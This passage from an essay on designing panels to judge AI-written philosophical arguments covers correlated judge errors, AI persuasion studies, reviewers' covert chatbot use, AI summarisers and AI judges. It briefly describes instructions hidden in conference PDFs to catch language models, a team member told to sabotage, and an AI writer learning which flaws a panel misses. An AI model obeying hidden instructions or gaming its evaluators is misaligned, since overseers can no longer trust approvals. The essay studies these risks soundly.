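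Comparing the results of such competitions over time will be difficult, because judges' standards may change. Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years, interviewing them and asking them to assess anonymised philosophical responses. According to Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026), the scholars increasingly recognised AI's formal competence, but also drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see what was missing, or they may have raised their standards because AI had met the old ones. A future committee might therefore score AI essays no higher than this year's even if the essays had improved. Including a few of this year's essays, unlabelled, among the new ones would help the organisers detect a change in standards.

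## Influences the judges share before they discuss anything

Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. They all read the same text, they usually have similar training, and one organiser chose them all. Sealing their answers can't remove these influences, which already affect the judges when they start writing.

### The text under review

People who forecast sea temperatures can each consult different records, but the ten philosophers all study the same text, whose author wrote it to convince them. If the prose makes it hard to notice that "survive" changes meaning, all ten face that difficulty.

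Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how shared evidence limits a jury's accuracy. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, their model allows for evidence that would mislead even a perfectly competent observer. They prove that as the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If that chance is 80% and each judge has a 90% chance of reading the evidence correctly, one judge is right 74% of the time. A majority of eleven is right just under 80% of the time, so adding a thousand more judges would improve accuracy very little.

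This limit applies to judging whether the teleporter's passenger dies, because the text may leave out something that would change an ideal reader's mind. It doesn't apply in the same way to judging whether the argument equivocates, since an ideal reader could detect that from the text alone. Real readers may miss it, so it matters how easily AI-written arguments persuade people who know the subject.

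The best evidence on experts comes from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when a physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought a source supported the AI's answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the well-supported wrong answers may have come from harder questions. Still, checking the evidence sometimes misled these experts.

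Experiments with the general public are larger but less relevant. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people chatted about British policy with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. Its lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Persuasion closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate.

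When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A philosopher reading two pages at her own pace is in a better position than someone facing a stream of long replies, so a word limit on the AI-written position may remove some of the AI's advantage.

Philosophers are also worse off because they never learn the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI that was always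 wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the AI that was always right did no better, at 38%.

Both of these studies used live conversations. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) is closer to the situation of a panel, which reads a fixed text. When a language model reworded arguments to make them more emotional, readers' accuracy at spotting fallacies fell by a relative 5.5%, and their score for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. Yet they rated the reworded arguments only slightly more convincing and often didn't notice the emotion. So a philosopher who feels unmoved by the prose may still be reading it less carefully.

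AI persuasion also has limits. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than 30-to-60-second campaign videos. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an everyday assistant slipped in arguments for or against a universal basic income when the conversation came near the topic, and this had little effect on users' political views. Philosophers with settled views on personal identity may be just as hard to persuade of an argument's conclusion, but they are less likely to have a settled view of the argument itself if they have never seen it before.

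None of these experiments tested philosophers, who have more practice than most people at analysing arguments. The medical results make it unsafe to assume that this practice is enough to stop fluent prose from affecting their ratings. But an organiser can't use those results to estimate how many points fluent prose adds to a philosopher's rating, and would have to measure that on her own panel.

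### Changing what the judges read

The organiser can give every judge the strongest available text for the opposite position. Cooper and colleagues hold that an argument is easier to evaluate alongside existing arguments and theories than in isolation. If the opposing text points out the shift in the meaning of "survive", judges don't have to find it themselves and only need to check whether the complaint is fair.

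However, the opposing text will also persuade judges. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults considered two trolley dilemmas, which ask whether to kill one person to save five. After an AI-generated counterargument, 32% reversed their judgment in one dilemma and 37% in the other. If one of a panel's two texts is much better written, the ratings may partly reflect the difference in writing. Using texts of equal length by equally able writers reduces this problem. But both texts may still assume, for example, that the passenger either survives completely or not at all, and then no judge will see that assumption challenged.

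Another remedy is to give different judges separately produced arguments for the same position. Five philosophers might read one argument that the passenger dies, and five might read another. A flaw in one argument then can't mislead the whole panel.

This works only if the texts have different sources. If an author defending this position has a 40% chance of equivocating on "survive", two independent authors would both do so 16% of the time. But if one AI model writes both texts, and it equivocates because of something it learned in training, the second text will probably repeat the mistake in other words, and the chance that both are flawed stays near 40%. Starting a new conversation doesn't change what the model learned in training. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, mention research suggesting that generative AI can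 make individuals more creative while making their collective output less diverse.

Models from different companies are a better choice, although Hossain and colleagues found that such models share many errors when judging, and they may also share errors when writing. Adding a text by a human philosopher would help more, but the philosopher and the models have probably all learned from the same famous papers on teleporters.

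Splitting the texts between groups also has drawbacks. If one group's average rating is 70 and the other's is 40, the second text may be weaker or its readers may be harsher. The ratings are also better evidence about the position than about the argument the organiser first wanted to assess.

### Measuring the text's influence

To find out how much the text sways its readers, the organiser can randomly assign half the judges to write their own analysis of the question before they see the AI-written position. The other half read the position straight away. The assignment is random because, if judges could choose, the most sceptical might all choose to write first. If the judges who wrote first give the argument an average score of 55 and the others give it 75, reading the text without preparation seems to add about 20 points.

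Ten judges are too few to measure this well on one text. If individual ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of five has a standard error of

20 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 12.6 points,

so even a 20-point gap could be chance. Detecting a true difference of 10 points four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 63 ratings in each group. Ten judges could supply these by rating 13 texts and switching groups from one text to the next, though a judge who has written several analyses may start to read every text differently.

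If the organiser also records how likely each judge thinks the conclusion is, before and after reading, she needs to know how much those answers would change without an argument. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a useful control. Readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph, and one of their five paragraphs was on an irrelevant topic, such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Any average change after that paragraph can't be due to an argument.

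A difference between the two groups doesn't show which group is right, since writing first can weaken the influence of a good text as well as a bad one. And if both groups miss the same flaw, their judgments may not differ.

### Common training

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers' training protects them from irrelevant influences. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated how morally bad it was to divert a runaway boxcar so that it killed one person instead of five. They also rated a case in which someone saved the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path or dropping him into it through a trapdoor.

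The order of the cases affected the answers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally bad if they saw the diversion first, and 56% did if they saw it second. Wording also affected which of two disaster programmes the philosophers preferred. When the outcomes were given as the number of people who would "die", 79% preferred the riskier programme, compared with 32% when the same outcomes were given as the number who would "be saved".

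The philosophers were no less susceptible than the comparison group. Familiarity with the cases, self-reported expertise and a previously stable opinion made no detectable difference. Instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case also made no detectable difference, although people who received them took about twice as long to answer. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, later research has confirmed the findings.

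The evidence that order influences judgments is weaker for general principles than for cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of the cases also influenced which moral principles philosophers then endorsed. The later study retested one of these principles, that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, and found no such influence.

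When judges all read the cases in the same order, an order effect pushes them all in the same direction. We would expect about three of ten ethicists to rate the cases equally if they all saw the diversion first, and about six if they all saw it second. An organiser who saw only one of these results could mistake it for the considered view of ten separate experts.

The participants typically answered within a minute or two and were reacting to cases, not assessing a written argument over an afternoon. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be swayed much. But arguments about personal identity rely heavily on cases, and every judge reads them in the order the author chose. The teleporter text might start with a machine that makes the copy while the original is still alive, so that the copy seems to be someone else, or with a body whose cells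 are replaced one by one, so that having the same matter seems unimportant.

The organiser can prepare two versions with the cases in opposite orders and give each to half the panel. If the ratings differ between the halves, she learns that they depend on something irrelevant, but not which order leads to better judgment. Reordering also can't correct an intuition that all the judges picked up in graduate school, because they would have it in any order.

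Training can also divide philosophers by specialism. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2012 study by Machery that found differences between subfields in judgments about what words refer to. But the divisions are often small. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*), 45% of respondents accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 49% of specialists in normative ethics.

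Philosophers' views on different questions are loosely correlated. After their first survey, Bourget and Chalmers reported that a few underlying components predicted much of the variation in philosophers' views. In their second survey, the two largest components explained only 12.3% and 8.8% of the variance, and Bourget and Chalmers found no large clusters of closely related views. An organiser therefore can't assume that two judges from different specialisms will disagree about teleporters, and has to ask them about the views that matter to the argument.

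### Who gets invited

Of the philosophers who answered the survey's question about the teleporter, 40% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, 35% towards the view that the person survives, and 25% gave some other response. Because neither view has a majority in the profession, the majority view on a panel of ten depends largely on who is on it.

To use invented figures, suppose that 70% of philosophers who think psychological continuity is enough for survival would say the passenger survives, and only 20% of those who think survival requires a continuing body would agree. A panel of ten drawn at random from the first group has an 85% chance of a majority for survival, while a panel from the second has a chance below 1%. The organiser therefore nearly settles the result when she decides whom to invite, even if she chooses the most distinguished people she knows and they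 never speak to each other.

Discussion is unlikely to undo this. Among people who answered both PhilPapers surveys, 11 years apart, the net shift towards or away from most positions was under 2%. Bourget and Chalmers think this supports the impression that philosophers don't often change their views. Asking about the argument instead of the conclusion helps, as Cooper and colleagues' raters showed, but the judges' school still influences what they check. Someone who already believes that survival requires a continuing body may accept the premise that says so without looking closely at its wording.

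Inviting everyone doesn't produce a balanced panel either. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 23% completed the survey. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as among those invited, while specialists in particular traditions, such as Asian or continental philosophy, were about half as common. About 80% of respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. Correcting for specialism and gender changed relatively few results by more than three percentage points, but it lowered the share who said that true contradictions are impossible from 54% to 45%.

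Recruiting judges from several schools can considerably increase the effective number of judges. If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a school and 0.1 between schools, the formula for that number, applied to the average correlation over all pairs, makes ten judges from one school equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Five from each of two schools are equivalent to 2.9, and two from each of five schools to 4.3. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, which uses a computer model, suggests similar benefits because a mixed jury can bring in different information and focus less on the same points. It also suggests that a jury may need members of a particular group if that group has especially strong evidence.

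The organiser still has to decide what counts as a school and how many seats each one gets. Equal seats give a small school more weight than it has in the profession, while proportional seats reproduce the profession's biases. She can at least set the categories before the AI writes anything, draw names at random within each, and publish how many people declined. Even a well-mixed panel shares the influence of the text she gives them, since every judge reads it.

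### When a good argument causes the agreement

If ten mathematicians accept a theorem after reading its proof, the proof's influence on all of them is not a problem. Likewise, philosophers who agree because an argument is good are doing what the organiser hoped for. A remedy for shared influences that made them less responsive to good arguments would make the panel worse.

Judges don't need to be independent of the argument. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independence between opinions, and holds that which one applies depends on factors such as evidence that everyone perceives. When a panel's members check the text, the panel needs their errors to be independent of each other.

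Suppose an argument equivocates, and a judge who checks each step has a 50% chance of noticing. If ten judges check it and their misses are independent, all ten will miss the flaw about once in a thousand cases. If only two check it and the other eight endorse it because it is well written, the organiser will see ten endorsements in a quarter of cases. A unanimous endorsement is therefore much weaker evidence for the argument when only two judges have checked it.

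Asking judges to explain their reasoning only partly separates those who checked the argument from those who were persuaded without checking it. A judge who checked it should be able to say what "survive" means in each premise and which step is weakest. But if the argument is clear, the other judges can often repeat it too.

A better test is whether judges would have approved a bad version. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers rated comments that contained a fallacy lower than comments that didn't, by 1.47 points when the comments had no source label, 1.28 when the label said AI, and only 0.42 when it said human. Readers apparently judged the reasoning less strictly when they thought a person had written it. A label is another influence the whole panel shares, so the organiser should avoid adding a respected philosopher's name to the text. The truthful label "AI" seems to reduce scrutiny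 only slightly.

A philosophy panel could use the same kind of comparison. The organiser randomly gives each judge either the original argument or a copy with a planted equivocation. If 90% approve the original and 80% approve the damaged copy, judges are almost as likely to approve an argument with that flaw as one without it. If only 20% approve the damaged copy, they are four and a half times as likely to approve the argument without the flaw. The organiser would need many judges or many texts to estimate these rates. As in the test for scoring individual judges, the planted flaw has to resemble the flaws AI systems produce.

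## AI tools used by the judges and the organisers

Sealing judgments also can't stop judges from consulting the same chatbot and submitting versions of its opinion. AI can affect a panel in other ways too: it can write the summaries judges read between rounds, it can serve as a judge, and the AI writer can be trained to produce what the panel likes.

### Private consultation

Researchers have measured private AI use among peer reviewers, whose work resembles a panel judge's. In 2026, ICML, the machine learning conference that Stelmakh and colleagues studied, banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to assess the work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey held afterwards, in which 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language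 model anyway. Under the looser policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, often because of their workload or because they weren't sure what was allowed. The true rates may be higher, since the survey excluded people the conference had already caught.

If philosophers broke a ban at the same rate, and independently of each other, all ten members of a panel would comply only about 8% of the time.

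The organiser would also struggle to find out who had broken a ban on AI. ICML hid instructions in each PDF telling any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI, and that the conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The flagged reviews were about 1.5% of those written under the ban, but the conference's organisers say the method may catch only careless users, who upload the file and paste the output. A philosopher who asks a chatbot whether an argument equivocates, then writes up the answer in her own words, would not be caught.

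Software that recognises AI prose flags far more reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that AI wrote all of the text in about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. But *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that sorting reviews into "human" and "AI" ignores the many in which a person makes the judgment and AI polishes the text. A panel's organiser needs to know whether AI supplied the judgment or only polished the text. Polishing does little harm to independence. Adopting a chatbot's verdict does a lot, but if the philosopher writes it up in their own prose, the software is less likely to flag it than polished text.

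Suppose six of the ten philosophers ask the same model about the teleporter argument and adopt its verdict. The panel then has at most five separate sources: the model and the other four judges. If the panel decides by majority, the model's verdict always wins, because it has six votes. Ten independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 85% of the time. If the model is also right 70% of the time, this panel is right only 70% of the time, whatever the other four think. If the panel averages ratings instead, the model gets 60% of the weight. With equally accurate sources, the average is as reliable as that of 2.5 independent judges.

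Consulting several models helps, but not much. Suppose the six judges use three models, two judges to each, and the models' errors correlate at 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models. The effective number of judges rises only from 2.5 to 3.4.

Using models from different companies is sensible, although the evidence that it reduces shared errors is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), where AI judges checked product labels for online shops, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models.

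In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies to forecast the probabilities of 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the stated probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they worked independently.

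Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT's release. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The human forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so these forecasters had little reason to copy the models. A philosopher who never learns whether she was right can't compare her accuracy with a model's in this way.

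### Disclosure, logged tools and offline sessions

Asking judges which AI tools they used is the easiest safeguard. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the policy of PREreview, a site where researchers review papers before journal publication, is meant to make AI use clear "without being punitive". That approach suits a panel, because a judge who expects to be removed for an honest answer has a reason to lie. The organiser should ask specific questions, such as which model the judge used, whether she rated the argument before using it, and which objections came from the model. Still, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' policies have not produced reliable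 disclosure.

The organiser can give the judges a chatbot that logs every exchange. If four judges raise the same objection, she can check the log to see whether they all got it from the chatbot. The log won't include anything a judge asks a different chatbot on their own phone. She can also assign different chatbots to judges at random, so that they don't all choose the most popular one.

A supervised session without internet access can keep judges from consulting AI tools for a few hours. This works for a two-page argument that judges first see at the session, but not for one that requires a week with the literature. It also can't undo earlier influence, such as months a philosopher may have spent discussing teleporters with a chatbot.

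### The case for allowing AI help

Banning AI could make the judges less accurate. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of 124 scholarly papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. The AI reviews were better on every measure and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Another AI model made most of the comparisons, but former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were which also preferred the AI's. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find certain flaws. If philosophers overlook equivocations as often, ten judges working independently and without AI could all miss the same one.

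King and Worthington did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviews. Ten reviews from one model are worse than ten from different people, even though a single AI review can be better than a single human one.

ICML's randomised trial provides some evidence about groups of reviewers. Kim and colleagues compared papers that the conference had randomly moved to the ban with papers left under the looser policy. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, so the policy didn't make reviewers more generous or more severe. These averages don't show whether reviewers stayed independent, because their errors can become more correlated without changing the average. But much more correlated errors would have cancelled out less within each paper, which should have spread out the papers' average scores. The standard deviation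 of those scores was slightly lower under the looser policy, at 0.72 compared with 0.74. This is only weak evidence against a large loss of independence, because many reviewers in both groups used AI and those who followed the looser policy didn't ask it for verdicts.

By the variance formula, if a shared assistant raises the correlation between ten judges' errors from 0.3 to 0.8, their average becomes more accurate only if the assistant also reduces each judge's error variance by more than 55%. That could happen if most of the error comes from missing a flaw that the assistant points out and the judges can check. It is unlikely if the judges mainly differ over whether a person is a body, because an assistant can shift their views on that without correcting any error.

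A good compromise is to let judges consult AI only after they have sealed a first rating, and to have them ask it for possible objections instead of a verdict. The judges can then check each objection against the text, and the organiser can see how the AI's objections changed their ratings.

### AI-written summaries between rounds

A facilitator may use an AI model to condense pages of comments. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes a procedure that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a small panel of senior experts and a human facilitator. Gemini summarises the published evidence, helps the facilitator write the questions, and answers them as an additional respondent.

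They tested the procedure in three stages. First, they used Gemini to try to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines from only the evidence available at the time. The results section reports a full match on 38 of 40 conclusions, but the discussion section gives 84% of 32. Next, they compared Gemini's answers on 20 statements about insomnia with those of six sleep specialists. Gemini's answers agreed with the majority's side on 19, but its arguments, unlike the specialists', never appealed to experience or practicality. Finally, panels of six experts assessed statements about sports training and reached some form of consensus on 92% of the 143 statements about endurance.

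The strength training study uses the term "consensus" generously. It counted 94 of 159 items as "conditional consensus", meaning that the experts' ratings differed but the facilitator could reconcile them using conditions the experts had stated. A single facilitator made these decisions, and Google funded the study. Gemini also helped write questions that it then answered, so its agreement with the experts may partly reflect how it had framed the issues for them.

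The new panels had only one round, so the experts never read an AI-written summary of each other's views. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used AI models as panellists and had an AI mediator write the feedback between rounds, including the main arguments for higher and lower estimates. But the paper's main accuracy tests used only one round, so they didn't test whether the mediator's summaries were any good.

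The best evidence on that comes from summaries of public opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, and the order in which the models read the opinions also mattered. Newer models may do better, but this fault matters more for a philosophy panel, because a judge who alone notices an equivocation is in the minority until the others read her objection.

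An AI summary may also favour comments written in the style of the text under review. King and Worthington cite research showing that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models. If this carries over to summaries, a smooth comment that one judge drafted with a chatbot could get more space than a colleague's blunt note that the second premise is false. The risk is probably greatest when the model that wrote the argument also summarises the objections, since it may restate them in the argument's terms. For example, the objection that "survive" has two meanings is hard to follow if the summary also uses the word in both senses.

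A human should therefore check the summary, ideally someone other than the facilitator. The checker first lists every separate objection in the original comments, then looks for each one in the summary. A summary can leave out minority views and still seem faithful, so reading it alone isn't enough. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research that found such omissions even among summaries with similar meanings. The organiser can also have the model summarise the comments again in reverse order and see which objections appear in only one of the two summaries. Using AI as the checker is risky because, in the public opinion study, the correlation between general-purpose AI models' ratings of summaries and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4.

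Even a careful human may miss the decisive objection in a clumsy comment. An alternative, considered in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), is to select some of the participants' own statements so that they represent the whole group fairly. This preserves the original wording, but a method that favours widely shared opinions could still drop an objection that only one judge raised. For ten judges, circulating every comment in full is the simplest precaution.

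### AI models as judges

An organiser who can't find enough philosophers might use AI models for some or all of the panel. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI models deliberate. Each model in a team of four first answered separately, then discussed the problem with the others for four rounds, and then gave a separate final answer. The researchers combined the final answers by majority vote. This sequence closely resembles the IDEA protocol.

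In one task, the models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One model, the team's expert, had received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The team's error was still 79% larger than the expert's own, and it was 82% larger when the researchers told the team which member was the expert. The team's main problem was therefore using the expert's information rather than identifying the expert. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit deserved a low rank because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another model called this a valid point but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

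Teams that compromised more often did worse in two of the three tasks of this kind, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams fell further behind their expert. But compromising also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

These tasks used small, older models. Pappu and colleagues gave teams of stronger models standard tests in subjects such as science and mathematics. The teams scored 6% to 41% below what they would have scored if they had adopted a correct answer whenever any member had one. That standard is demanding because the best member changes from question to question. The teams were only slightly behind the best single model on four of the five tests, and about ten percentage points behind on the fifth. When they were told which member was likely to be best on each question, they beat the best single model on four tests. The results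 are still worrying for a philosophy panel, since nobody could tell it which judge to follow.

Suppose one AI judge notices the equivocation and rates the teleporter argument at 20, while three others rate it at 70. If they settle on 60, they have treated the objection as one opinion among four, but an argument that equivocates on its central term doesn't deserve a 60. The organiser should therefore keep the first answers and require the other judges to accept or rebut each objection before giving a final rating.

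AI judges that never talk to each other avoid these compromises but still share errors. In *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, and adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Human annotators' errors were less correlated on the same data, but the comparison favours humans because the answer key was the majority view of human annotators.

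Pairing strong models with weaker ones makes a panel's errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weaker models to six leading ones. But on the same test, a majority vote of three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, so an organiser who chose judges only for their independence would have picked the less accurate panel.

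Giving one model several personas, as Murray and colleagues did, is even less certain to add diversity, because a persona described as a Buddhist philosopher may share every blind spot of the underlying model. Lorenz and Fritz averaged the answers of five such simulated experts to predict how well AI agents would do on cybersecurity tests. The two leading models they tried were typically off by only about five percentage points, but the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value just 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz argue that success on questions like these is necessary for trusting estimates that nobody can check, but they don't claim that it is sufficient.

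AI judges can also learn their standards from experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Its staff interview experts at length about concrete examples, turn the experts' reasoning into written standards, and adjust an AI judge until it reproduces expert labels. When the judge picked out unsuitable sources in AI-written news answers, its agreement with experts was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two standard AI systems that had to devise their own criteria scored 0.03 and 0.30. The judge agreed with experts much less about the overall quality of an answer's sources, with a correlation of 0.37.

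This method could produce a useful checker for narrow faults such as equivocation, but it represents a divided profession poorly, because a senior expert or a vote turns each disagreement into a single correct label. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this loses meaningful ambiguity. A judge built from interviews with ten philosophers would also apply one set of standards to every case, so running it ten times would not reproduce the ten philosophers' views.

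A panel that includes AI judges should report their ratings separately from the humans'. The organiser can exclude the model that wrote the argument, and can estimate how correlated the other models' errors are by giving them arguments with planted flaws. This test may not detect intuitions the models share, such as one about personal identity.

### When the writer has learned from the panel

AI can also weaken a panel's verdict before the judges receive the text, because models are trained on published philosophy, which may include the judges' own papers. Suppose a judge has argued in print that survival requires a continuing body, and the AI's argument uses her premise and one of her examples. She may find the argument convincing because it repeats her own view, in which case her approval adds little independent support for that view.

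Models may also inherit biases that the judges share. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters and language models tended to err in similar ways across topics. The correlation was 0.87, but it came from only five topic categories, so it is suggestive at most.

The problem gets worse when developers use a panel's ratings for training. Hossain and colleagues say developers already train language models on AI judges' preferences, and Speed and Metwally recommend training future models on expert panels' outputs. A model rewarded for approval can learn to write sounder arguments, but it can also learn which flaws the panel misses, and it is rewarded equally for both.

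The table uses invented figures to show the effect. It assumes that half of the arguments in each round are sound, and that the developer trains the writer on the panel's ratings after each round.

| Use of the same panel | Sound arguments approved | Unsound arguments approved | Chance that an approved argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 85% | 40% | 68% |
| Third | 90% | 60% | 60% |

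The judges are as careful in the third round as in the first, but their approval is weaker evidence that an argument is sound, because the unsound arguments they see increasingly have the flaws they tend to miss. Training may also raise the share of sound arguments. If that share rose to 80% by the third round, 86% of approved arguments would be sound, a higher share than in the first round. But that is only six percentage points above the 80% the organiser could have assumed without the panel.

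The same thing can happen without any training. If an unsound argument has a 20% chance of approval and the panel's mistakes are independent, a developer who submits five different ones has a 67% chance of getting at least one approved, and can then report only the success. The organiser should therefore record every submission, including rejected drafts.

A fresh panel is the most direct remedy, as long as the developer has never seen its members' ratings. The organiser can have both panels rate the same batch of arguments. If the old panel approves 80% and the new one 55%, the writer has probably learned the old panel's tastes, though the new judges may simply be stricter. Having both panels also rate some arguments written before the training would help distinguish these explanations.

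Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but keep their test questions secret so that AI companies can't tailor models to them, and they aim to replace about a third of the questions over time. A philosophy panel could likewise publish its scoring rules and withhold individual ratings until it has finished its work. Until then, outsiders couldn't check the ratings, and once the organiser published them, any developer could train on them.

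Fresh judges are also scarce in a field with perhaps a few hundred specialists. They have read much the same papers as the judges they replace, so a writer that has learned to get flaws past the first panel may get many of them past the second. If the two panels approve the same share of arguments, the writer may not have exploited the first panel, or both panels may be missing the same flaws.

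## A worked design for a panel judging an AI-written position

The design below combines most of these safeguards in a single procedure, though none of the studies behind it tested the whole. Researchers have measured how sealed estimates, feedback, discussion and second estimates affect accuracy, but only on questions with known answers, such as almanac facts, sea temperatures and whether a study would replicate. Cooper and colleagues used blind ratings and discussion on philosophical arguments, but had no true answers to score the ratings against. The design takes much of its structure from Hemming and colleagues' guide to IDEA. They intend IDEA for "scientific questions (not value judgments)", so using it for a panel on ethics goes beyond its intended use.

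Even in medicine, there is little evidence for the details. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, compared 16 sets of guidelines and found full agreement on only six points, all of which this design follows: an organiser should break the question into smaller parts, use five to ten experts, make their roles explicit, try the exercise out first, record the experts' reasons, and combine the answers only afterwards. They found a lack of evidence for almost every other choice.

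### Splitting the argument

Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Suppose an AI system writes 600 words on whether the happiness a child would have is a reason to have the child. The organiser reduces the text to three numbered claims:

1. If a child's life would be full of suffering, that is a moral reason not to have the child.
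2. If a bad life is a reason against creating someone, a good life is a reason in favour.
3. So if a child's life would be good, that is a moral reason to have the child.

Most of the text defends the second premise, mainly by arguing that it would be arbitrary to count suffering and ignore happiness. Some philosophers accept the first premise but reject the second, a combination they call the procreation asymmetry.

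The judges will rate how well the text supports each premise, whether the conclusion follows, and how strong the argument is overall. They will also estimate how likely the conclusion is to be true.

Every judge works from the same split, so a mistake in it misleads them all. If the organiser wrote "duty" instead of "reason" in the conclusion, the argument would look much weaker than it is. Hemming and colleagues advise having at least two outside experts review the questions, and two philosophers from outside the panel could also check the split. The judges should still get the full text, with space to add a premise the organiser left out.

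The organiser must also decide what the judges may take for granted. One text in Cooper and colleagues' dataset argues that choosing a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it relies on person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The raters weren't sure whether to score the critique on how convincing such views seem at first, or to consider the well-known arguments against them. The same problem will arise here, because person-affecting views are a common reason for rejecting the second premise. The simplest rule is for judges to consider the standard objections and replies, whether or not the text mentions them.

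### Recruiting the judges

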